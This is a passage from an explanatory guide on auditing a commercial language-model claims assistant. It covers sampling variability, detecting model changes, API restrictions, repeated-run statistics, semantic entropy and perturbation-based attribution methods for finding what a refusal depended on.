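Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the insurer is studying. The assistant would always start with "stain" and could well refuse the claim every time, whereas the assistant customers use pays it in 40% of runs. Temperature zero helps to separate variation caused by sampling from variation caused by serving, but the insurer should measure how often each answer occurs at the settings it actually uses.

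### When the model itself changes

Servers can also start using a different model. Whether the insurer would know depends partly on the model name in its requests. Anthropic says each model name from its 4.6 generation onwards refers to one fixed snapshot, whose weights and configuration it doesn't change. Some earlier names, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", are aliases for the most recent dated snapshot of a version, so an insurer using one could have received a new snapshot without editing its code. Someone using a chat app may not be able to choose a fixed version.

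A customer largely has to trust a provider's promise that a model version is fixed, but can look for signs of a change. Fu and colleagues mention work by Will Cai and others that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise version of a model. A simpler method is to run the same test files at regular intervals, with the same context and settings, and compare how often each answer appears.

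Suppose the burst-pipe file produced 60 refusals in 100 runs in September and 45 in 100 runs in December. A standard test for comparing two proportions divides the difference by the amount of variation one would expect from chance:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the two refusal rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs, and $\hat p$ is the refusal rate across all runs, 105 out of 200, or 0.525. The result is 0.15 divided by 0.0706, or about 2.1. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time.

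That is suggestive for one file but weak if the insurer tests many. With 20 files and a 5% threshold, it should expect about one false alarm each time it runs the tests. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of files, which gives 0.25%. The drop from 60 to 45 would then not count as a change. Borderline files are the most useful for detecting changes, because a small shift in the model's scores moves their answer rates furthest. A file that the assistant refuses every time may not reveal the shift.

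A positive result would show that something changed between September and December, but not what. The insurer should first check its own records to rule out a changed instruction or setting. A negative result would not rule out a model update, since an update could change the model's answers about burst pipes without changing its answers on any of the test files.

This kind of test cannot detect some changes. If a provider splits requests evenly at random between the two versions in the earlier example, with refusal rates of 90% and 30%, the verdicts will look exactly like those of a single model with a 60% refusal rate, however many times the insurer repeats the request. Other recorded details might reveal the split, such as answer lengths that fall into two distinct clusters. If the provider instead switches versions from one day to the next, the daily refusal rates will cluster around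 90% and 30%, which the insurer can easily spot if it has recorded the times.

The insurer also has limited time to run these tests. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November. An insurer that used this model to make a decision in September and received a complaint about it in December would have its records but could not repeat the run on Anthropic's API. It therefore makes sense to run the important comparisons as soon as a retirement notice arrives.

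### What current interfaces allow

Many methods for explaining a model's behaviour assume that the investigator can adjust the sampling, read token probabilities, see the reasoning trace and supply the start of an answer. The newest commercial models often don't allow these things.

Customers have almost no control over sampling on Anthropic's recent models. Two common settings, top-k and top-p, limit which tokens the software can pick. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*. With top-p at 0.9, the claims assistant could never start with "policy", because "stain" and "pipe" already account for 92%. Anthropic's reference for its Ruby library states that models released after Claude Opus 4.6 don't accept top-k and don't support setting top-p. That includes Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.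 The library's request options also include no seed and no way to ask for token probabilities. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page from Amazon's cloud service AWS, states that customers of that model must set temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset.

A service may ignore a setting instead of rejecting it with an error message, so a log could show "temperature 0" for a run that never used it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for that model. To check, the insurer could ask the model for a random word 50 times at temperature zero and 50 times at the default. If the answers are equally varied, the setting probably has no effect.

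Other providers' interfaces have the gaps described earlier. OpenAI provides token probabilities only for some models, setting a seed may not guarantee the same output, and both OpenAI and Google show a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text.

| What the insurer may lack | What this prevents | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Control of temperature | Switching off sampling to see whether serving alone changes the answer | Measure answer rates at the normal setting |
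| A seed | Replaying a run exactly | Compare many runs with many runs |
| Token probabilities | Spotting a close call from a single run | Repeat the run and count |
| The raw reasoning trace | Finding the word where two runs parted | Compare summaries, with caution |
| The option to start the answer | Keeping half of a run and generating the rest again | Restart an agent between its steps |
| Freedom to edit earlier turns | Changing an early message while keeping the later reasoning | Edit the message and rerun everything after it |

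Losing prefill, the option to write the start of the model's answer, probably does the most damage. With it, the insurer could start the answer with "The pipe" and count how often it ends in "pay". Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that prefill returns an error on both models, and recommends instructions in the system prompt instead. Those may be adequate for controlling an answer's format, but they are a poor substitute in an investigation, because an instruction to begin with "The pipe" adds to the context and could affect the verdict by drawing attention to the pipe.

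The restriction on editing earlier turns mainly affects agents that work in several steps. Anthropic's API returns each piece of reasoning in an encrypted block, which the customer sends back with the next request. On Fable 5.2, the request fails if the customer changes the instructions, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back a block from a later turn. The insurer can still replay the conversation unchanged up to a tool result and generate what follows many times, but it can't make a small edit near the beginning and keep the reasoning that came after it.

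This restriction doesn't affect a single request, such as one that contains the whole claim file and asks for a verdict, because there is no earlier reasoning to preserve. The insurer can delete the sentence about the stain, resend the file as often as it likes and count the refusals. This test is the most useful one for the manager's question, and it works even on the most restricted models.

An outside investigator may be unable to replay a saved conversation with its original context. According to Anthropic, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use that block on Fable 5.2 and several other recent models. If a regulator replays the insurer's saved conversation from an unlinked account, the API removes the reasoning and continues without returning an error. The regulator would then be studying a run with a different context from the original, and might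 not realise it. It would be better for the insurer to run the tests from its own account while the regulator watches.

If the insurer ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have all the missing controls, including seeds, token probabilities, raw traces and batch-invariant kernels. That would be a good way to develop and check its methods. But the results would describe the open model, and the manager wants to know about the model that refused the claim.

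## Repeating the run to learn how often each answer appears

The insurer can't read the model's probabilities, but it can estimate them by sending the same file many times and counting the answers. Earlier examples assumed a refusal rate, usually 60%. Suppose the insurer sends Monday's saved context 40 times under the original settings and gets 26 refusals and 14 payments. Its estimate of the answer rate for "refuse" is 26/40, or 65%.

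### What 40 runs can show

Another 40 runs would probably give a slightly different count, so the estimate needs a margin of error. A good choice is the Wilson interval. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ runs gave the answer, the two ends of the interval are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96, and about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. With 26 refusals in 40 runs, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49.5% to 77.9%. This range includes 50%, so the insurer can't quite rule out that the assistant refuses and pays equally often.

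Many textbooks give a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which works about as well here but fails when all the runs agree. For 40 refusals in 40 runs, it gives a margin of error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval is 91% to 100%. For ten refusals in ten runs, the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%, so ten identical answers don't show that the model always gives that answer. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) use Wilson intervals in *Same Patient, Different Order*, a study of clinical agents, because some of their counts were zero.

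The same caution applies to answers that never appear. The model did not refer the claim to a human in any of the 40 runs, but the true referral rate could still be almost 9%. To show that the rate was below 1%, the insurer would need about 400 runs without a referral.

These calculations assume that every run is a separate draw from one output distribution. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) tested only open models, partly because a commercial service may have an undisclosed cache. If a cache returned one stored answer 40 times, the model would appear perfectly consistent. The insurer should also decide on the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the count looks convincing would bias the result.

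At a refusal rate of 65%, the chance that two runs of the unchanged file disagree is

$$2 \times 0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.455$$

or about 45%. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 65%, the figure could be anywhere from 34% to 50%.

People sometimes report how often a model changed its answer at least once, but that figure rises with the number of runs. At a refusal rate of 65%, the chance of seeing both answers is 45% in two runs, 88% in five and 99% in ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which other researchers can compare with their own even if they used a different number of runs.

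### How many runs it takes to detect a change

Suppose something lowers the refusal rate from 65% to 55%. The insurer wants an experiment with 80% power, meaning that it would detect a change of this size 80% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. The number of runs it needs in each condition is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

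where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. Here the top line is about 7.85 × 0.475 and the bottom line is 0.01, so the insurer needs roughly 370 runs before the change and 370 after it.

| Change in refusal rate | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 65% to 60% | about 1,470 |
| 65% to 55% | about 370 |
| 65% to 45% | about 93 |
| 65% to 25% | about 20 |

Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The rounding noise in the previous section moved the refusal rate from 59.6% to 60.4%, and the insurer would need nearly 60,000 runs per condition to detect that. If removing one sentence cut the rate from 65% to 5%, about a dozen runs per condition would be enough. (The formula gives six, but it is unreliable for such small numbers.) So it usually makes sense to start with a few dozen runs to look for large effects, and to do hundreds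 only if a small effect would matter.

Researchers still draw conclusions from far fewer runs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) is unusual in checking one of its own conclusions. Claude Opus 5 appeared to have an advantage over Opus 4.8, but this was based on a single run of the older model through the test problems, and new runs about a day later did not confirm it. A similar gap between two Sonnet models held up, though on fewer problems.

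### Counting answers in free text

Verdicts are easy to count because each run ends in one word. If the assistant instead wrote a letter to the claimant in each run, the letters would probably all be worded differently, even if they all refused the claim. The insurer would have to group them by meaning before counting them.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known way of grouping answers by meaning, which builds on 2023 work by Kuhn and others. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass this test. Another language model checks each new answer against one member of each existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

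They then calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\ln P(c)$$

$P(c)$ is the probability that an answer to this context falls into group $c$. Someone who can see token probabilities can use them to estimate $P(c)$. For people who can't, Farquhar and colleagues also give a "discrete" version, which estimates $P(c)$ as the share of sampled answers in the group. They found that it performed about as well, so the insurer should lose little by using it.

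Suppose the assistant writes ten letters about the burst pipe:

| Meaning of the letter | Letters | Share | $-P\ln P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is refused | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| The claim will be paid | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| The insurer needs a plumber's report first | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. If all ten letters had meant the same thing, it would have been 0. Treating every difference in wording as a different answer would have given ten groups of one letter each and an entropy of 2.30.

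Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect "confabulations", their word for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. They drew ten answers to each question from models such as LLaMA 2 and checked whether mistakes were more common when entropy was high. On their main measure, a score of 0.5 means a method separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

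Counts are more useful than entropy for explaining a decision because they show which answer is more common. An assistant that refuses a claim 65% of the time has the same entropy as one that pays it 65% of the time. Entropy is better for finding, among thousands of files, the ones on which the assistant's answers vary most.

Small samples also tend to make the entropy estimate too low because they miss rare meanings. A meaning that appears in 5% of answers has a 60% chance of being absent from ten runs. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes newer work that finds this underestimate in the usual approximations and corrects it by estimating the total number of meanings.

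### How grouping can mislead

Whether two answers mean the same thing depends on what the reader wants to know. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in some runs and "1 October 1998" in others. Their method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although the exact day probably didn't matter.

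The insurer would have the same problem. "We refuse the claim because the stain shows a slow leak" entails "We refuse the claim", but not the other way round, so a strict checker would put them in different groups. If four of the six refusals cite a slow leak and two cite missing evidence of a burst, splitting them raises the semantic entropy of the ten letters from 0.90 to 1.28. Someone studying why the assistant refuses should probably keep those groups separate, but should merge them to calculate the refusal rate.

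A checking model can also make plain mistakes. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that separating answers that agree makes the tested model look less consistent than it is, while merging answers that differ makes it look more consistent. It cites audits in which language models grouped answers with about 94% accuracy. But those audits covered short factual answers, and a letter that asks for a plumber's report while sounding like a refusal is harder to classify.

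A model's judgements can also vary between runs. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test in which AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, had two models grade the same 52 submissions four times each against a detailed checklist. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Opus 5.5 was still the more consistent of the two on individual checklist items, which is possible because a change in just one item can change the overall grade.

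Other methods replace the checking model with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, argue that this makes the groups easier to inspect, with little loss in performance. But someone still has to decide how close two texts must be to go in the same group. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses a threshold for this, and raising it produces fewer and broader groups.

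The insurer can avoid most of these difficulties by defining its groups, such as refusal, payment and request for more evidence, before it reads any letters. It should then have a person classify a sample of the letters without seeing the model's classifications, and check how often the two agree.

### The same 719 questions, ten times each

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journal articles was true or false. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. They repeated each prompt ten times, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

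| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |

GPT-5 mini gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses, as they stress, but it got about half of those wrong every time. Its answer changed on only 13.2% of all the hypotheses. In *AI gets a D*, an account of the study from Washington State University, where the lead author works, Cicek says that asking the same question repeatedly brings different answers, but for most of the hypotheses the answer stayed the same.

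The answers that never changed may be more worrying than those that did. GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time when the research had failed to support a hypothesis, because it strongly tended to answer "true". Repeating the run would not have exposed that tendency without the published results to compare against.

Both models are now old, and GPT-5 mini was not OpenAI's strongest model even when it was new. The study illustrates the method well, but its results are a poor guide to how often current models change their answers.

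### Newer models and agents

Larger models seem to answer simple questions more consistently. Pinhanez and colleagues asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B, a small model, gave the same choice at least nine times on 53% of the questions, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did so on 98%.

The evidence on agents is less encouraging. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of a set of customer-service and research tasks. They measured consistency as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. This is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Consistency was low for every model. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest were not reliably more consistent than older ones. Smaller models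 were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

Five runs is a small sample for this measure, and small samples often come out lopsided by chance. An agent that succeeds 65% of the time has a true score of 0.09, but the formula gives 0.27 on average with five runs. If anything, the published scores make the agents look more consistent than they were.

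Newer models still vary from run to run. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents try to reconstruct a circuit by experimenting on its pins. Two runs of the same task differed on average by 15.4 percentage points in functional score for GPT-6-Astra, and by 16.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are rough because they come from only two runs on each of 18 tasks, but they make it unlikely that the best models now behave the same way every time.

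An agent's behaviour can vary between runs even when its final result doesn't. Bellibatlu and colleagues had two small open models carry out tasks in a simulated medical records system, five times each, and compared the orders the agents placed. With Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7, the orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks where it placed any. On 28 of them, the differences included a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. Yet on 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark marked every run as a failure.

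Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents chose the same tools in the same order more reliably than they filled in the same details (0.87 against 0.69 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement). The variation in details had no clear link to success in that study, but in a prescription it obviously could matter. If the insurer's assistant can order payments, the insurer should count how often each amount appears, as well as each verdict.

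Standard measures of agreement can also mislead when nearly every answer is the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On questions about acquiring nuclear weapons, GPT's alpha was 0.17, although its five runs agreed on nearly every question. If one option accounts for nearly all the answers, chance would produce almost perfect agreement, so a single different answer can pull alpha down sharply. Reporting the counts next to any such measure avoids the confusion.

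### Rewording the question is a different experiment

All the runs so far used the same context. Researchers also study how answers vary when they reword an instruction without changing its meaning, which is easy to confuse with how answers vary when the context stays the same.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, call the effect of rewording "sensitivity". They had language models sort short texts into categories, using 30 versions of the instructions and a temperature of zero. For each text, they calculated the average probability $\bar p_y$ of each category $y$ across the 30 versions, and then

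$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y} \bar p_y \ln \bar p_y$$

where $C$ is the number of categories. This is the same entropy as before, divided by its maximum, so that 0 means every version led to the same category and 1 means an even spread.

One of their examples asked Llama 3 to classify questions by topic. "When did the Hindenberg crash?" had a sensitivity of 0.67, and only 17 of the 30 versions led to the correct category, "Number". When they added a sentence explaining that questions about dates belong in that category, the sensitivity fell to 0.08 and the correct answers rose to 29. The original instructions had left the category unclear, and the rewordings exposed it. (The fix was less effective elsewhere. A question about Kennedy's election went from 10 correct answers to only 15.)

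The temperature of zero is essential here. Suppose the insurer tried 30 wordings once each on its own model, which samples normally, and the wording had no effect. It would still expect about 65% refusals and 35% payments, and the formula would give a sensitivity of about 0.93, entirely because of sampling.

To separate the two, the insurer has to run each wording many times. If $p_w$ is the refusal rate for wording $w$ and $\bar p$ is the average of these rates, then

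$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p_w(1-p_w) + \text{variance of } p_w$$

The left side is the total variation in the answers. On the right, the first term is the variation between runs of the same wording, and the second is the variation between wordings. If three wordings produce refusal rates of 80%, 65% and 50%, the total is 0.2275, with 0.2125 from repeated runs and 0.015 from wording. The 30-point gap between the highest and lowest rates matters a great deal to a claimant, but differences in wording account for only 7% of the variation in individual answers.

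*Brittlebench* (2026) uses a similar breakdown, with a third part for question difficulty. In creative writing tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variation in output to repeated runs of the same prompt. It warns that this noise can be mistaken for an effect of wording when single samples are used.

Repeating one wording many times gives a precise rate for that wording, but doesn't show what would happen with another. For the manager's question about Monday, the exact original instructions are the right ones to repeat. Rewordings become relevant if she wants to know whether her explanation would still hold after a minor edit.

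### Is sensitivity to wording real?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from the way researchers scored the answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 formats. The conventional scoring method treats the option to which a model assigns the highest probability as its answer. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across formats, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model compared the meaning of Gemma's written answers with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

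This is a serious objection to studies that use rigid scoring. It may partly apply to Errica and colleagues, who counted any invalid answer as an extra category, so a change in formatting could be scored as a change in answer. But it doesn't explain the Hindenburg example, where clarifying one category fixed most of the errors.

Hua and colleagues' data also show that individual answers were less stable than the averages. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of the questions were answered correctly in all 12 formats or incorrectly in all 12. For a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. If rewording turns some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, the average accuracy barely changes. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* describes the same pattern on some benchmarks, where more than half of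 the answers switched between right and wrong while accuracy stayed level.

So the two studies are mostly compatible. Someone comparing models by their average scores can worry less about wording than earlier work suggested, as long as the scoring recognises correct answers in any format. The insurer's manager still has reason to worry about it, because she has to explain a decision on one file. In tests of agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that the effect of rewording still varied substantially between models, and that the latest models had improved only modestly.

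### Stable answers can be wrong

Repeating the run only measures how concentrated the output distribution is. If the assistant had refused the burst-pipe claim in all 40 runs, the manager still could not have concluded that the refusal was correct, because a model that has learned a mistaken rule about slow leaks can apply it every time.

Models are often sure of wrong answers. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was sure of its answers to 98% of the questions, and was both sure and wrong on 18% of them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence, and the method scored 0.58 on the scale where 0.5 is useless. Farquhar and colleagues had already warned that it can't catch errors that a model makes consistently. Two models can also consistently give opposite answers, as *CoE* (2026) points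 out, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

Agreement between runs is still some evidence that an answer is correct, especially at higher temperatures. A low temperature can produce ten identical answers even when that answer is only slightly more likely than the others. When Pinhanez and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3 8B from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 53% to 11%, but the share of those answers that were correct rose from 81% to 94%.

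### Why a majority vote isn't an explanation

The insurer could make its decisions more consistent by running each file several times and taking the most common answer. If the model refuses a claim in 65% of runs, a majority of 11 runs would be refusals 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 runs would be refusals about 99.9% of the time. With 101 runs, two clerks handling the same file would hardly ever get different answers.

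A majority vote would hide the variation in the model's answers without reducing it, since 35% of individual runs would still end in payment. It could also hide a fall in the refusal rate from 65% to 55%, because "refuse" would still usually win. *Into the Unknown* takes a majority of its four judgements on each checklist item and counts a tie as a failure, so an item that passed 4–0 counts the same in its headline scores as one that passed 3–1.

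A vote can be a reasonable way to choose an answer, particularly if the most common answer is usually correct. To explain an answer, though, the insurer should keep the full count. When the answers for a file split 26 to 14, a small change in the context could well change the outcome, so that file is a good place to look for what the answer depends on.

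## Changing the context to find what the answer depends on

The adjuster's note in the claim file mentions the stain, so it is an obvious possible cause of the refusal. To test this, the insurer can run the file many times without the note and compare the answers with those for the original file. Researchers call a deliberate change like this a perturbation. If everything else stays the same and the refusal rate changes by more than chance would explain, removing the note caused the change.

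Suppose the clerk prepares two altered versions of Monday's file. One leaves out the adjuster's note. The other gives the claimant a different name wherever it appears, which ought not to matter. The clerk runs all three versions in turn, so that any change on the provider's servers affects them equally. With invented results:

| Version | Refusals in 40 runs | Refusal rate | Change from the original | 95% interval for the change |
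|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 26 | 65% | | |
| Adjuster's note removed | 12 | 30% | fall of 35 points | fall of 15 to fall of 55 |
| Claimant's name changed | 25 | 62.5% | fall of 2.5 points | fall of 24 to rise of 19 |

The note clearly matters, since even the low end of the interval is a fall of 15 points.

The result for the name does not rule out a large effect. The two versions differ by one refusal, but the true effect could still be a fall of about 24 points, which would be serious if the name alone caused it. The manager can report only that she found no effect in 40 runs. Bringing the margin of error down to five points would take about 700 runs of each version. Even then she would have compared only two names, so she should try several.

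### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Removing the note takes away what the adjuster wrote, but if the insurer's instructions tell the assistant to read the note, its absence could itself affect the verdict. To check, the clerk can substitute a bland note of similar length that records only that the adjuster visited on Tuesday and measured the kitchen. If the refusal rate is again about 30%, the content of the original note made the difference, rather than the absence of a note.

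The same choice comes up for a single sentence, as Hitchcock's golfer suggested. With more invented results:

| Wording in the adjuster's note | Refusals in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| "an old-looking stain" (original) | 26 |
| "a stain" | 14 |
| "a fresh-looking stain" | 6 |
| Sentence deleted | 2 |
| "no sign of earlier leaks" | 1 |

The deletion shows that the assistant rarely refuses unless the note mentions a stain, and the rewordings show that much of this effect comes from how old the stain seems. The second finding is more useful to the manager because, although she can't ask adjusters to leave stains out of their notes, she can ask them to be careful about calling a stain old.

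Deletion is a good way to start. A program can do it without anyone writing new text, and it works well for material whose absence wouldn't be noticeable, such as one of ten retrieved documents. A neutral replacement is better for anything that is normally present, such as a name, a date or a required form. A realistic alternative is best for questions about one particular fact and for recommendations about future files, because those files will contain similar wording. It takes more care to write, though. "A fresh-looking stain" removes a reason to suspect a slow leak but also adds a reason to believe in a burst, so the insurer should report the exact wording with the result.

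Deleting only the sentence about the stain lowered the refusal rate to 5%, while removing the whole note lowered it to 30%. This can happen if the note also contains evidence in the claimant's favour, such as the adjuster's record of a fresh split in the pipe. Removing the whole note then removes evidence on both sides.

### Testing every word

So far, the manager has tested only parts of the file that she already had in mind. To find a dependence that nobody suspected, she could test every word. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method for this, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). In one of its examples, a model's legal advice is sensitive to a person's name.

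The method works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt 40 times.
2. Replace one word with a near neighbour, meaning a word of similar meaning. Rauba and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest these, such as "Accused", "Respondent" and "Litigant" for "Defendant".
3. Run the altered prompt 40 times.
4. Turn every answer into an embedding and measure how far apart the answers are, both within each set of 40 and between the two sets.
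5. Combine these measurements into one number, the energy distance.
6. Calculate how often chance alone would produce an energy distance at least this large. This is the p-value.
7. Repeat for the word's other neighbours and for every place where the word appears, and average the results.

If $X$ is the set of original answers, $Y$ the set of answers to the altered prompt, and $\bar d$ the average distance between two answers, the energy distance is

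$$E = 2\,\bar d(X,Y) - \bar d(X,X) - \bar d(Y,Y)$$

If the swap had no effect, an answer from $X$ and an answer from $Y$ would be about as far apart as two answers from the same set, and $E$ would be close to zero.

The formula also works for verdicts, with a distance of 0 between two answers that agree and 1 between two that don't. In the claim file, two original runs disagree 45.5% of the time, two runs without the adjuster's note disagree 42% of the time, and one run of each kind disagree 56% of the time. The energy distance is

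$$2 \times 0.56 - 0.455 - 0.42 = 0.245$$

For the change of name it is only 0.00125.

To get the p-value, the method mixes all 80 answers, deals them at random into two groups of 40 and recalculates the energy distance. It does this 500 times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. For the adjuster's note, this would happen in about 0.3% of shuffles, so chance is a poor explanation. For the name, it would happen every time, because the real groups already split the 51 refusals as evenly as possible. The p-value is therefore 1, the highest possible, but the true effect could still be a fall of 24 points.

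Rauba and colleagues don't always allow for this. In a clinical example, they tested the words in a description of a patient with heart failure, and none of the five most influential words had a statistically significant effect. They conclude that DBSA "confirms the LLM's stability", but the lack of a significant result doesn't rule out an effect, just as the manager can't rule out an effect of the name. Averaging the p-values across synonyms makes the problem worse. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is about 0.33, which hides the first synonym's strong effect.

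A word can also be important despite a low score. Changing "stain" to "mark" might leave the refusal rate at 65% because the sentence still means the same thing, even though deleting the sentence lowers the rate to 5%. Near neighbours are good for finding answers that depend on wording when they shouldn't, but poor for finding the facts a decision depends on.

### The trouble with testing many words

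DBSA is also expensive. With three synonyms per word, a claim file of 1,000 words would need about 120,000 runs.

Even if the insurer could afford them, about 50 of 1,000 irrelevant words would appear to matter at the usual 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by the number of words, as with the test files earlier, would lower it to 0.005%. But 500 shuffles can't measure a p-value that small, because each shuffle counts for 0.2%. The published algorithm doesn't correct for the number of words. Rauba and colleagues describe DBSA as an exploratory tool, and its results are best treated as suggestions to test again.

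Picking out the largest effect also exaggerates it. Suppose the insurer deletes each of 60 sentences in turn and runs each version 40 times, and no deletion changes the true refusal rate of 65%. By chance, the version with the fewest refusals would typically come out about 17 points below the true rate. The remedy is to retest the few sentences with the largest apparent effects, using only the new runs for the final estimate.

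### Working down from passages to phrases

Starting with whole passages and looking more closely only at those that matter takes far fewer runs. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called MExGen that takes this approach. MExGen gives each part of the context an attribution, a score for how much that part contributed to the output.

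A score has to be a number, but the output is text. MExGen therefore needs a "scalarizer", a function that turns an output into a number, usually by measuring how similar it is to the original output. An outsider can use several scalarizers that need only the text. The insurer has an even simpler option, which is to count "refuse" as 1 and "pay" as 0 and take the average over many runs. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat the model as giving one output per input, so someone testing a model that samples its answers has to add the repetition.)

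The simplest version of MExGen removes one part at a time. If $S(x)$ is the number for the original context and $S(x_{-i})$ the number with part $i$ removed, the attribution of part $i$ is

$$\xi_i = S(x) - S(x_{-i})$$

This is the basic experiment again, and the adjuster's note scores 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35.

A second version, C-LIME, removes a few parts at once in many different combinations, and then fits a linear model to the results:

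$$S \approx w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is that part's attribution. C-LIME adapts an older method, LIME, which typically uses thousands of altered inputs. C-LIME needs only about five or ten altered inputs for each part of the context.

After scoring the large parts, MExGen splits the highest-scoring ones into smaller units and scores those. In the claim file, the clerk could test the three documents, then the eight sentences of the adjuster's note, then the twelve words of one sentence. At 40 runs per deletion, those 23 deletions take 920 runs. Deleting each word of a 1,000-word file in turn would take 40,000.

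To test MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the text with the highest scores, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. A larger change means the method found text that mattered more. MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, an existing method, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The gap was largest for Llama 3 answering questions about short passages, where the C-LIME version of MExGen scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. Removing one part at a time was nearly as good as the more elaborate versions, so people without a programmer can use this simpler method and lose little.

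MExGen also beat the models' own rankings of the most important parts of their context, though the scores were close (14.1 against 13.5) with DeepSeek-V3 on one set of news articles.

This test uses deletion both to produce the explanation and to judge it. It therefore shows that MExGen is good at finding text whose removal changes the output, but not whether a more realistic edit would have had the same effect.

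Working downwards can also miss important details, because MExGen looks inside only the passages that score well as a whole. If the stain and the split pipe had pushed the verdict equally in opposite directions, the adjuster's note would have scored zero, and MExGen would not have looked inside it. The insurer should therefore split up any passage that contains arguments for both sides, whatever its overall score.

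### Searching for an edit that changes the answer

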